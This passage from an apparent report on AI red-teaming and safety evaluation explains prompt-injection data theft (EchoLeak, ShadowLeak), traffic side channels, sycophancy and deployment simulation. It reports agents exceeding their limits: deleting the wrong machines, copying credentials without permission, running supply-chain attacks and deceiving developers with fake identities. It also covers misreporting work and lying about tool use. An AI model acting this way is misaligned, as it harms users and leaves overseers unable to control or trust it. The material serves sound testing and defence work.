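Testers can also use invented secrets to check what an assistant reveals from its context. They put the secrets in a test mailbox, run a prompt-injection test and search everything that leaves the system for the secrets. The search includes disguised forms, because an attacker may encode the data to get it past a filter.

A tester who reads only the visible answer can miss a leak, as the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot shows. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from the account published by Aim Labs, the security researchers who discovered the flaw. Copilot can read a company's emails and files, so when an employee asked it a question, it could retrieve an attacker's email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email then made Copilot put sensitive details in a web address in its answer. The employee's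 app contacted that address automatically, which sent the details to the attacker. The employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft had three defences against this. A classifier looked for prompt injections, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and the app could contact only approved sites. The attack got past all three. It bypassed the site restriction by going through an approved Microsoft service that would fetch other pages on request.

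Aim Labs built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft began repairs in the spring and completed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to do anything. Both companies made the flaw public on 11 June, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, or high. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, also lists 9.3 in its record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

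Researchers had found prompt injections that could steal data from production AI systems before EchoLeak, though Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, reported in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which a hostile email made the assistant collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. The user had to click the link for the data to leave.

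ShadowLeak, another case from 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and could also read the user's Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email could make the agent find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing what it had found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might have seen nothing. A tester outside OpenAI would have needed to control the receiving website to see the data arrive. Researchers reported the flaw in June, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

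Before release, a developer can test whether hidden instructions cause a model to put private data in an answer. But EchoLeak also depended on how the app displayed answers and on its list of approved sites, so only a test of the assembled product could have found the whole attack. A developer might also add a connector or change that list long after the model has passed its tests.

### Data exposed to other users

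Software bugs outside the model can expose one user's data to another. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the bug to an open-source library it used for caching. After a cancelled request, the library could return one user's data to another.

A red team testing the model alone would never have found this leak. A tester using the finished product might also have missed it with one account and a few careful requests. The test has to reproduce heavy use, with many accounts active at once and some requests cancelled partway through. Each account should contain a different invented secret, so that if one appears outside its account, the tester knows where it came from.

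STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-54130* (2026) records a simpler flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A critical function didn't check who was calling it, so someone without an account could use it to obtain information. The flaw had a severity score of 9.8. The record lists an official fix and no known exploitation, but doesn't identify whose information was at risk. Testers can look for this kind of flaw by repeating a product's requests while logged out or logged in as somebody else.

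Features for sharing conversations need the same testing. A tester can share a conversation containing an invented secret, open the link without logging in, and check whether messages added later also appear. The link should stop working after the owner deletes the conversation, and search engines shouldn't list it unless the owner agreed.

Response times can also reveal one user's data to another. Some services save the results of recent prompts to answer similar ones faster. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) summarises research by Zheng and colleagues showing that an attacker whose requests run on the same hardware can exploit this by sending guesses and timing the replies. An unusually quick reply suggests that someone else has recently sent something similar.

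### Whisper Leak and network traffic

McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft studied what an eavesdropper could learn from encrypted chatbot traffic. The eavesdropper might be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the data packets. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as they generate it, so the packets form a pattern that depends on the text.

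The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timings alone, and tested the classifiers on wordings held back from training.

The main score combines the share of target conversations a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct. The best classifier scored at least 97% on 17 of the 28 models. The paper's text gives the figure as over 98%, but its table of results doesn't support that. Scores were about 82% to 84% for Google's Gemini models and lower for two of Amazon's.

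McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well an eavesdropper would do if there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that the eavesdropper could find 20% of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms. This projection is fragile because the test set was probably small. The percentages they report fit a set of about 2,300 unrelated questions, so a single false alarm in the test would correspond to more than four per 10,000 unrelated conversations. For a classifier set to find half the money-laundering conversations, that one false alarm would cut the share of alarms that were correct from 100% to 10.5%, the figure they report for four of the models.

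The researchers advise interpreting their results conservatively. They tested only one topic, and real traffic is messier than theirs. But their classifiers improved with more data, and a real eavesdropper could watch the same person over many conversations. The study clearly shows that traffic can reveal a conversation's topic, but not how well this would work for mass surveillance.

McDonald and Bar Or tried three defences. Adding random padding to each piece of the answer reduced the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9% on one model. Sending several tokens together or injecting fake packets had similarly modest effects on GPT-4o mini, although grouping five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tried. They think padding probably makes current attacks impractical, but none of the defences removes the leak completely.

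The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025 and published in November. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October for the models it hosts on Azure. Other providers declined to act, and some never replied despite several reminders. The providers had some warning, because a 2024 study by Weiss and colleagues had already reconstructed chatbots' answers from packet sizes, and the internet company Cloudflare had responded by adding random padding.

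Engineers can create a new leak of this kind without changing the model. In speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model, the system guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them. Correct guesses arrive in bursts, and the bursts vary with the text. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study in which an eavesdropper used this pattern to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent. Accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 100% across four versions of speculative decoding, compared with 2% for random guessing. When the models were set to vary their answers more, accuracy fell to 24% for one version but stayed at 99.6% for another.

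A developer should therefore repeat the traffic test whenever it changes how it serves a model. Outsiders can also run the test, since they need only an ordinary account and recordings of their own traffic.

### How much developers disclose

Developers' reports are much more useful for judging misuse safeguards than for judging privacy. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI gives the computing time it spent searching for jailbreaks and the share of harmful biology and cyber examples that its monitors caught. OpenAI also says that it uses advanced filtering to reduce personal information in the training data, but not how much remains. The card's prompt-injection scores for connectors are relevant to privacy, but they cover attempts to mislead the model in general, so they don't show how often an attack would have exposed private data.

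Google's memorisation tests are more informative because they measure the memorised text that the model outputs, but they cover only one of the four routes. Readers also need to know whether Google tested the model before or after chat training, because chat training hid memorised text so completely in ChatGPT.

Part of the difference is that a system card describes a model, while many privacy leaks come from the product around it. Product flaws tend to appear in public vulnerability records after the developer has fixed them, and the records can be very short. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), for example, summarizes in a single sentence another Copilot flaw that could disclose information. The record was published four months after EchoLeak, and the flaw was also scored at 9.3.

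A customer can ask the vendor for the missing details. For memorisation, these are the model version tested, the number of samples, and whether the vendor counted approximate copies. For the product, they are when someone last tried to reach one account's data from another, and whether the vendor has tested its encrypted traffic since it last changed its servers.

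## Testing for unsafe answers and unauthorised actions

In a safety test, the tester plays an ordinary user and has no safeguards to break through. The tester has to find the rare situations in which the model fails, then judge whether its answer or action was harmful. That judgement is often harder than telling whether a model has given instructions for a bomb.

### Hard cases from real conversations

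Cases that earlier models handled badly are a good starting point for tests. OpenAI builds its Production Benchmarks from conversations that represent difficult examples in real traffic, focusing on cases its existing models weren't yet handling well. It introduced the benchmarks because recent models were scoring close to the maximum on its older tests.

OpenAI tests each model on the same conversations, without the surrounding safeguards, and a grader checks whether the output breaks OpenAI's content policies. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 performed about as well as earlier reasoning models in every category except gore.

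The error rates in this test are much higher than in ordinary use, because OpenAI left out the easy conversations. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, and all 10 are among the 100 hardest. A benchmark made only of those 100 would show a failure rate of 10%, 1,000 times the rate in ordinary use. To estimate the ordinary rate, OpenAI uses the new model to replay a more representative sample of past conversations.

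The benchmark is better suited to comparing models, but the comparison probably favours new ones. Its cases come from the weaknesses of earlier models, so they may not cover new weaknesses. A developer can also train a model on the kinds of failure it has collected. Adding some difficult cases from other sources would reduce this bias. Scores from different system cards aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI changes its policies, graders and test sets.

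The benchmark can't measure whether a model refuses too much, so testers also need harmless requests that look risky. For example, a model should answer a tenant who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots how safely the model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is with legitimate ones, and reports that Astra improved on both.

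### Long conversations with simulated users

Some failures develop only over a long conversation. Testers can miss them by writing all the user's messages in advance, because the user then can't react to a slightly bad answer in a way that leads to a worse one. For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI therefore uses simulated users who respond to what the model has just written. These conversations are realistic but deliberately difficult, so the model's error rate in them doesn't show how often it fails in ordinary use.

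OpenAI's standard tests grade only the model's final reply. In its tests of longer conversations, OpenAI grades every reply and reports the share that comply with its policies. This share can make a model look safer than it would seem over a whole conversation. If 98% of replies complied and failures were independent, about 45% of conversations with 30 replies would contain a violation. Real failures probably cluster in fewer conversations, so testers should also report the share of conversations that contain a violation.

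Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. OpenAI also tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals what the user intends. It ran these tests with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Its tests for users under 18 had the protections for teenagers on. Readers of the card therefore have to check which safeguards were on for each result.

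Simulated users also share a weakness with human testers, who can only play the people they think of.

### Errors in grading

Developers often use language models to grade these tests, because people can't read thousands of long conversations quickly. Some of the graders' mistakes are systematic.

Answer length often affects test scores. HealthBench, a test of how well and how safely models answer health questions, gives credit for each useful point, so longer answers have more chances to earn it. OpenAI now subtracts points from answers longer than 2,000 characters and adds points to shorter ones. This adjustment lowered GPT-5.1's score from 64.2 to 50.9 and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's from 55.6 to 57.0. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on how heavily OpenAI penalises length.

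When unsafe answers are rare, most of the answers a grader flags can be harmless. Suppose 10 of 100,000 answers are unsafe, and a grader catches all ten but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless answers. It will flag about 110 answers, about 100 of them harmless. OpenAI acknowledges that its automatic labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviour. People can remove most false alarms by reading the flagged answers, but this doesn't reveal what the grader missed. To estimate that, testers can mix in answers they already know are unsafe and count how many the grader catches.

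### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Graders usually look only for the failures they have been told to look for. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version got through the company's checks.

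The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased sycophancy further, since people sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer.

The new version generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The safety evaluations focused on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide, and no launch test measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new product features, so a routine update like this one may not have had any.

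Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But some felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether this impression outweighed good scores and satisfied users. It launched the update, and later called that the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting the model's flattery. OpenAI's A/B tests use measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which the company had just trained the model partly to earn. Flattery often pleases people at the time, so it can look like an improvement in a test that measures whether users are pleased.

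OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Users soon found that ChatGPT would praise almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it supported delusions and destructive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder described embracing hunger pangs and dizziness and asked for affirmations to celebrate this, which ChatGPT wrote. A tester could have had the same conversation in a few minutes before release.

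By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a few days' exposure could have affected many users.

OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has a section on avoiding it. A red team can look for similar gaps in testing by checking that at least one test covers each of a developer's published rules.

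After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It said it would announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

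### Harmful persuasion on request

A model may also give harmful help to someone who asks for it without using a jailbreak. FAR.AI tested released models for this in 2025 with its Attempt to Persuade Eval, in which a model has to persuade a simulated user on topics ranging from matters of opinion to conspiracy theories and violent crime.

*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tests whether a model tries to persuade a simulated user, not whether it succeeds. This is sensible, because a simulated user's change of mind is weak evidence about real people, and nobody could ethically test terrorist recruitment on real people. The paper reports that leading models attempted persuasion on many harmful topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, tried to persuade a user to join ISIS, though a model willing to write recruitment material may not be good at it. The automated grades agreed closely with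 human ones, so grading errors probably don't explain the reported attempts.

FAR.AI disclosed its results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), reports far fewer attempts from a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In some cases, the rate fell by more than 50 percentage points. FAR.AI says its disclosures led Google and OpenAI to make fixes. This is plausible, but GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were new models and might have improved anyway.

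### Agents that exceed their instructions

When a model can act, testers have to check what it changed as well as what it told the user. OpenAI tests for accidental damage by planting a user's changes among the files an agent has to work on, then checking whether the agent preserves them. It also measures how often the agent both finishes the task and leaves the user's changes alone. On this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol matched GPT-5.5.

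OpenAI also tests agents in realistic workplace software, such as email and sales tools. The tasks contain ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely. This matters because an agent's failure on an impossible task may only reflect bad task design.

OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions on when the agent should stop and get the user's approval, such as before buying something. The table shows the share of bad outcomes for two models.

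| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All misaligned outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Users get the policy by default, so the results with it better reflect how the product behaves. The policy prevented about four-fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions but didn't reduce Astra's data leaks. Developers who build on these models can customise the policy, so they should repeat the test with their own version.

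These tasks only contain traps that somebody thought of. To look for other failures, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the last turn of its staff's past coding tasks in a simulated workspace. A monitor read each model's reasoning and graded its behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means an action that a reasonable user probably wouldn't anticipate and would strongly object to.

Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when its staff used Sol for real work. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, killed their active processes and may have destroyed unsaved work. In another, a user asked Sol to keep a job running, and Sol searched for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine without permission.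 Sol also wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew it hadn't.

OpenAI suspects that Sol takes unauthorised actions partly because it is more persistent than GPT-5.5 at the highest reasoning settings. System prompts that emphasise persistence can make the problem worse, so testers should use the same prompts and settings as customers will.

OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. In a later comparison for Astra's release, the monitor flagged Sol at level 3 or above in 73 of 54,218 tasks (0.135%) and Astra in 34 (0.063%). At Sol's rate, a company that gave it 100 similar tasks a day would see about one such action a week. Milder problems, such as overstated confidence, were common, with level 1 or 2 flags on 19.46% of Sol's tasks and 13.62% of Astra's. OpenAI cautions that its staff and customers do different work, so these figures don't directly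 measure how the models behave for the public.

### UK AISI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's own tests suggested that Astra respects limits much better than Sol. In one test, OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding test system. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. UK AISI ran a different test in September 2026 and found that Astra behaved worse than Sol.

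UK AISI based its scenarios on recent cases in which AI agents had attacked real open-source projects during testing. Each scenario gives the model a difficult hacking exercise and what appears to be accidental internet access. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) explains that most scenarios start partway through, with a summary of earlier work, including failed attempts, to avoid simulating hours of it. Other language models simulate the tools and their responses, and the system can go back and correct a response if the tested model notices a mistake. UK AISI ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns, and graded the runs using language models whose judgements human reviewers had validated.

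OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which puts malicious code into software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports rates of 6.3% for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, both older models. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

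Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for approval is therefore a weak safeguard if nobody is there to refuse. Tests of unattended agents should include cases where the reply is vague or never comes.

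Clearer instructions sharply reduced how often Astra went out of scope. In earlier UK AISI tests reported in OpenAI's system card, it did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. UK AISI published a rate of 29.2% later that month, more than double the 12%, so neither figure should be treated as a fixed property of the model.

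UK AISI's findings may be consistent with OpenAI's, because the two tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI planted its shortcut in the test system, while UK AISI's targets were on a simulated internet. OpenAI warns that finding no attacks in its test is limited evidence about other tasks. In addition, UK AISI's main figure counts completed attacks, and Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, so skill rather than willingness may explain part of the gap. But UK AISI also found more unsanctioned activity of other kinds from Astra, which skill explains less well.

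Recording how far each attempt gets helps to separate a model's willingness from its skill. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), UK AISI's follow-up to the July incident, does this using five stages, from investigating an outside target to trying to deliver malicious code to it. A model that often reaches the fourth stage but rarely completes the fifth might become more dangerous simply by becoming more capable.

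UK AISI ran the test with Astra's cyber classifiers switched off, using scenarios designed to bring out this behaviour and very unlike most people's use of ChatGPT. The 29.2% therefore doesn't estimate how often the released product would attack anyone. The test does show that the model alone doesn't reliably avoid such attacks in these situations, so preventing them depends on the surrounding safeguards. This matters most for the small group with access to Astra's full cyber capabilities, but also for everyone else whenever a classifier misses something.

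Some evidence also comes from tests that weren't designed to tempt the models. UK AISI found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations. It defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

A test with the classifiers off can't show whether they would have stopped the attacks, although OpenAI designed them to do so. Testers could find out by repeating the scenarios with the classifiers on and recording the step at which they intervene. If they block only the malicious code, the model may already have deceived several developers.

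It is also unclear whether Astra would behave this way outside a simulation. UK AISI considers this the main limitation, since Astra may have noticed signs that the environment was artificial. Even if it did, the behaviour could still cause harm, because other developers' models have attacked real targets after wrongly concluding that they were in a simulation.

A simulation can also leave out defences on the victim's side. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the simulated company network GPT-6.2 Astra broke into had automated protection but nobody to respond to an attack. A real company's security team might have noticed the attack and stopped it. A misconfigured router also gave the model a better starting position than UK AISI had intended.

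## Comparing findings from before and after release

Each stage of testing tends to reveal some kinds of flaw and miss others.

| Risk class | Testing before release tends to reveal | It tends to miss | Testing and use after release tend to reveal | They tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Weaknesses in single safeguards, and jailbreaks that take privileged access to develop | How far an attacker gets before a ban | Attacks that work from an ordinary account | What the model could do without its safeguards |
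| Security | How easily hidden instructions divert the model | Attack chains that run through the surrounding software | Complete attacks on the assembled product | Which layer stopped a failed attack |
| Privacy | Text memorised in training | Leaks between accounts, through connectors and in network traffic | Leaks from the running product | Memorised text that chat training hides |
| Safety | Known kinds of failure, in deliberately hard cases | Rare failures, and kinds that nobody wrote a test for | How often failures occur in real use | Harm that users don't notice or report |

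Release itself causes some of these differences. For example, researchers can measure how often real users encounter a failure only after people start using the model. But other things usually change around then too, including who does the testing, how much they can see, how long they have, how the product is set up and who decides what to publish. If two tests differ in several of these ways, comparing their results won't show which difference mattered.

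### What else changes besides the release

Differences in attackers' skill alone can greatly change red-team findings. In FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5, the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks about 12 times as often as the random ones. If FAR.AI had run the random attacks before release and the expert's attacks afterwards, the model would have seemed to become much less safe.

Testers' level of access can also be hard to separate from the stage of testing. In 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards with far more access than a real attacker would have. It found product settings that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed these flaws and says that testing the whole product was especially useful. The work continued through two launches, so it is unclear whether the flaws were found before or after release.

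Failure rates can change over time even without a new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked weekly rates of various categories of misbehaviour in ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. At the median, a category's rate varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI was updating system prompts during these periods, which may explain part of the variation. Tests in March and May can therefore give different results for what looks like the same product.

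Test settings also affect the comparison. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT in August 2026, it ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because most use is at similar settings. It ran its capability tests at the highest setting. An outsider who tests the product at the highest setting may find failures that the published safety scores don't cover.

It can be unclear whether a finding came before or after release. GPT-5.6 had a limited release before its general one, so a flaw that an early customer found in between would come after the first release but before the second. Publication dates don't resolve this either, because OpenAI added new prompt-injection results to the general-release card on 3 August.

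### Why the GPT-5.6 results don't show that it became safer

UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, while FAR.AI found none in the released model. The two tests differed in almost every respect, so these results alone don't show that OpenAI had fixed the problem before FAR.AI's test.

| | UK AISI | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Successive versions before general release | Released model |
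| Access | Monitor's reasoning, exact policy wording, live classifier results | Ordinary paid interface |
| Method | Experts who adapted their attacks | 1,500 attacks written in advance |
| Tasks | Cyber, including long tasks for agents | Chat requests in five domains |
| Repairs | OpenAI repaired flaws between rounds | OpenAI had already repaired the flaws UK AISI reported |

The repairs probably made some attacks harder. OpenAI says it improved GPT-5.6's classifiers partly by covering more of the universal jailbreaks its automated search had found. This should help most against known techniques, which made up most of FAR.AI's toolkit, and less against an expert who invents new ones.

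FAR.AI's clean result also doesn't rule out up to about 300,000 undiscovered jailbreaks within its own toolkit, since the upper limit is about three working jailbreaks per 1,000 combinations and there are over 100 million possible combinations. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that its cost estimates are for a low-effort attacker and that the result isn't a certificate of safety.

To separate the effect of the release from the effect of the testers, UK AISI's experts and FAR.AI's toolkit would each have to attack both the early and the released versions. Only two of those four results are public. If FAR.AI's toolkit had also found nothing in the early versions, its clean result on the released model would not indicate whether the repairs worked. If UK AISI's experts had needed weeks to break the released version with the same access as before, that would be good evidence of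 improvement.

UK AISI also broke GPT-5.5, and FAR.AI again did not. The same split on two models suggests that the difference in methods explains much of the gap, although OpenAI had also updated GPT-5.5's safeguards between the two tests.

### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI can hold most of these factors constant for failures in ordinary use. Before release, it replays real past conversations using the new model, then applies the same measurements to the model's own real conversations after release. Williams and colleagues call this method deployment simulation and describe it in five steps.

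1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. It cuts each one off after a message from the user, so that the next answer is missing.
2. The new model writes the missing answer, in an environment that imitates the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI wasn't already tracking.
4. A language model grades every answer for each kind of failure, using fixed instructions. The share of answers it flags is the forecast prevalence.
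5. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real answers, and OpenAI compares the result with the forecast.

OpenAI removes identifying details first and uses only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models.

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed users' conversations with GPT-5.5, graded the new model's answers, and forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. The forecast covers what the model itself would write, so users might see fewer violations if another safeguard blocks some of them.

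OpenAI also replayed the conversations with GPT-5.5 and compared the two simulations. This is fairer than comparing simulated answers from Sol with real answers from GPT-5.5, because any flaw in the simulation should affect both models. On average, the models produced about the same amount of disallowed content. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and bad responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a fairly loose test of significance and didn't correct for checking many categories at once. With this test, chance alone would make up to about one in ten categories appear to change, so these two changes may not be real.

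### How large a sample has to be

Most harmful failures are rare enough that a test of ordinary conversations needs a very large sample. Suppose the true rate of harassment violations is 8.6 per 100,000 turns. The chance that one turn has no violation is 1 − 0.000086. If the turns are independent, the chance that 10,000 turns in a row have none is

(1 − 0.000086)^10,000 ≈ 0.42.

A test of 10,000 turns would miss the failure about 42% of the time. A team needs about 35,000 turns to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation.

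One violation isn't enough to estimate the rate. At the same true rate, a sample of 100,000 turns would usually contain 4 to 14 violations, so one team might report a rate three times as high as another's even if the models don't differ. To get within about 20% of the true rate, a team needs roughly 100 violations, which would take more than a million turns.

Turns in real conversations aren't fully independent. If somebody spends an hour trying to get abusive messages out of a model, that one conversation may contain a dozen violations. A tester therefore learns less from a thousand turns in 20 conversations than from a thousand turns in a thousand conversations. Someone judging a test needs to know both the number of turns and the number of conversations.

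Testers can find more failures in a smaller sample by choosing difficult conversations, but the resulting failure rate doesn't describe ordinary use, as with OpenAI's Production Benchmarks. Williams and colleagues suggest, as a future improvement to their method, choosing difficult conversations and then correcting the rate for that choice.

### How OpenAI measures the error

OpenAI judges a forecast by its symmetric multiplicative error, which is

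max(estimate ÷ actual, actual ÷ estimate).

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast of half or double the true rate scores 2. This ratio suits rare failures better than subtraction does, because an error of 5 per 100,000 hardly matters if the true rate is 300 but matters a lot if it is 1. The ratio can't be calculated if either rate is zero, so Williams and colleagues add a small correction to the counts.

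The GPT-5.6 system card gives a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content. OpenAI got this figure by having GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations and comparing the result with what GPT-5.5 had done in the originals. It measures how well the simulation imitates the product, but it doesn't test the forecasts for GPT-5.6, which also depend on predicting what people will ask a new model. For misaligned behaviour, such as claiming to have finished work that it hadn't, the median was 1.5.

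If the harassment forecast were off by a factor of 1.2, the true rate would be between about 7 and 10 per 100,000. But half of the categories have errors larger than the median. OpenAI also couldn't fairly check the forecasts in its GPT-5.5 card, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

The best evidence comes from GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues forecast how often the model would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, without looking at the real outcomes. The table gives five of these kinds, with rates per 100,000 turns.

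| Behaviour | Real rate, previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled between models, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. It also predicted a large fall in calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search, but the rate of that behaviour tripled too.

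OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across its forecasts for several GPT-5 models. The simplest forecast to compare this with is that the new model will fail as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues expected their simulation to beat this guess on GPT-5.4, but overall it didn't. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score wasn't better.

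The simulation did better when a category's real rate had changed. Of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it beat the simple guess in 8. Developers most want to know about these categories, but they can't know in advance which ones they will be, and a predicted change may just be an error in the simulation.

The method also did much better than OpenAI's usual benchmark of hard cases from real conversations. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 large changes in disallowed content across three releases. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 and the benchmark for 7, which is barely better than chance. A developer relying on the benchmark alone could easily think a model had improved when it was about to get worse in use.

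To find the source of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which kept the model and the users' messages the same as in real use. The largest errors remained, so the simulated product must have differed from the real one. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference in how their system generated answers, which they have since fixed. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5 if the simulation had matched the product perfectly. For these failures, product configuration explained the largest errors much more than the change in what people asked did.

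### What the simulation can't forecast

A forecast based on old conversations can't show how people will use features added later. The GPT-5.6 forecast also left out conversations with images or other media and covered only ChatGPT. It would be of little use for predicting how the model behaves with access to repair tickets, as in the earlier example of the housing association's assistant.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions change files and other systems. OpenAI can't let an untested model repeat those actions on live systems, since that could cause the harm the test is meant to detect, so it has another language model imitate the tools. To measure realism, a third model is shown a real run and a simulated one and has to pick the real one. Random guessing would pick the simulated run half the time. For GPT-5.5, the third model picked the best version of the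 simulation 49.5% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 42%, so the simulation was good but still sometimes distinguishable from a real run.

OpenAI says that the method also can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations, but it would happen about once a day in a product with ten million conversations a day. If such a failure is serious enough, testers have to look for it deliberately.

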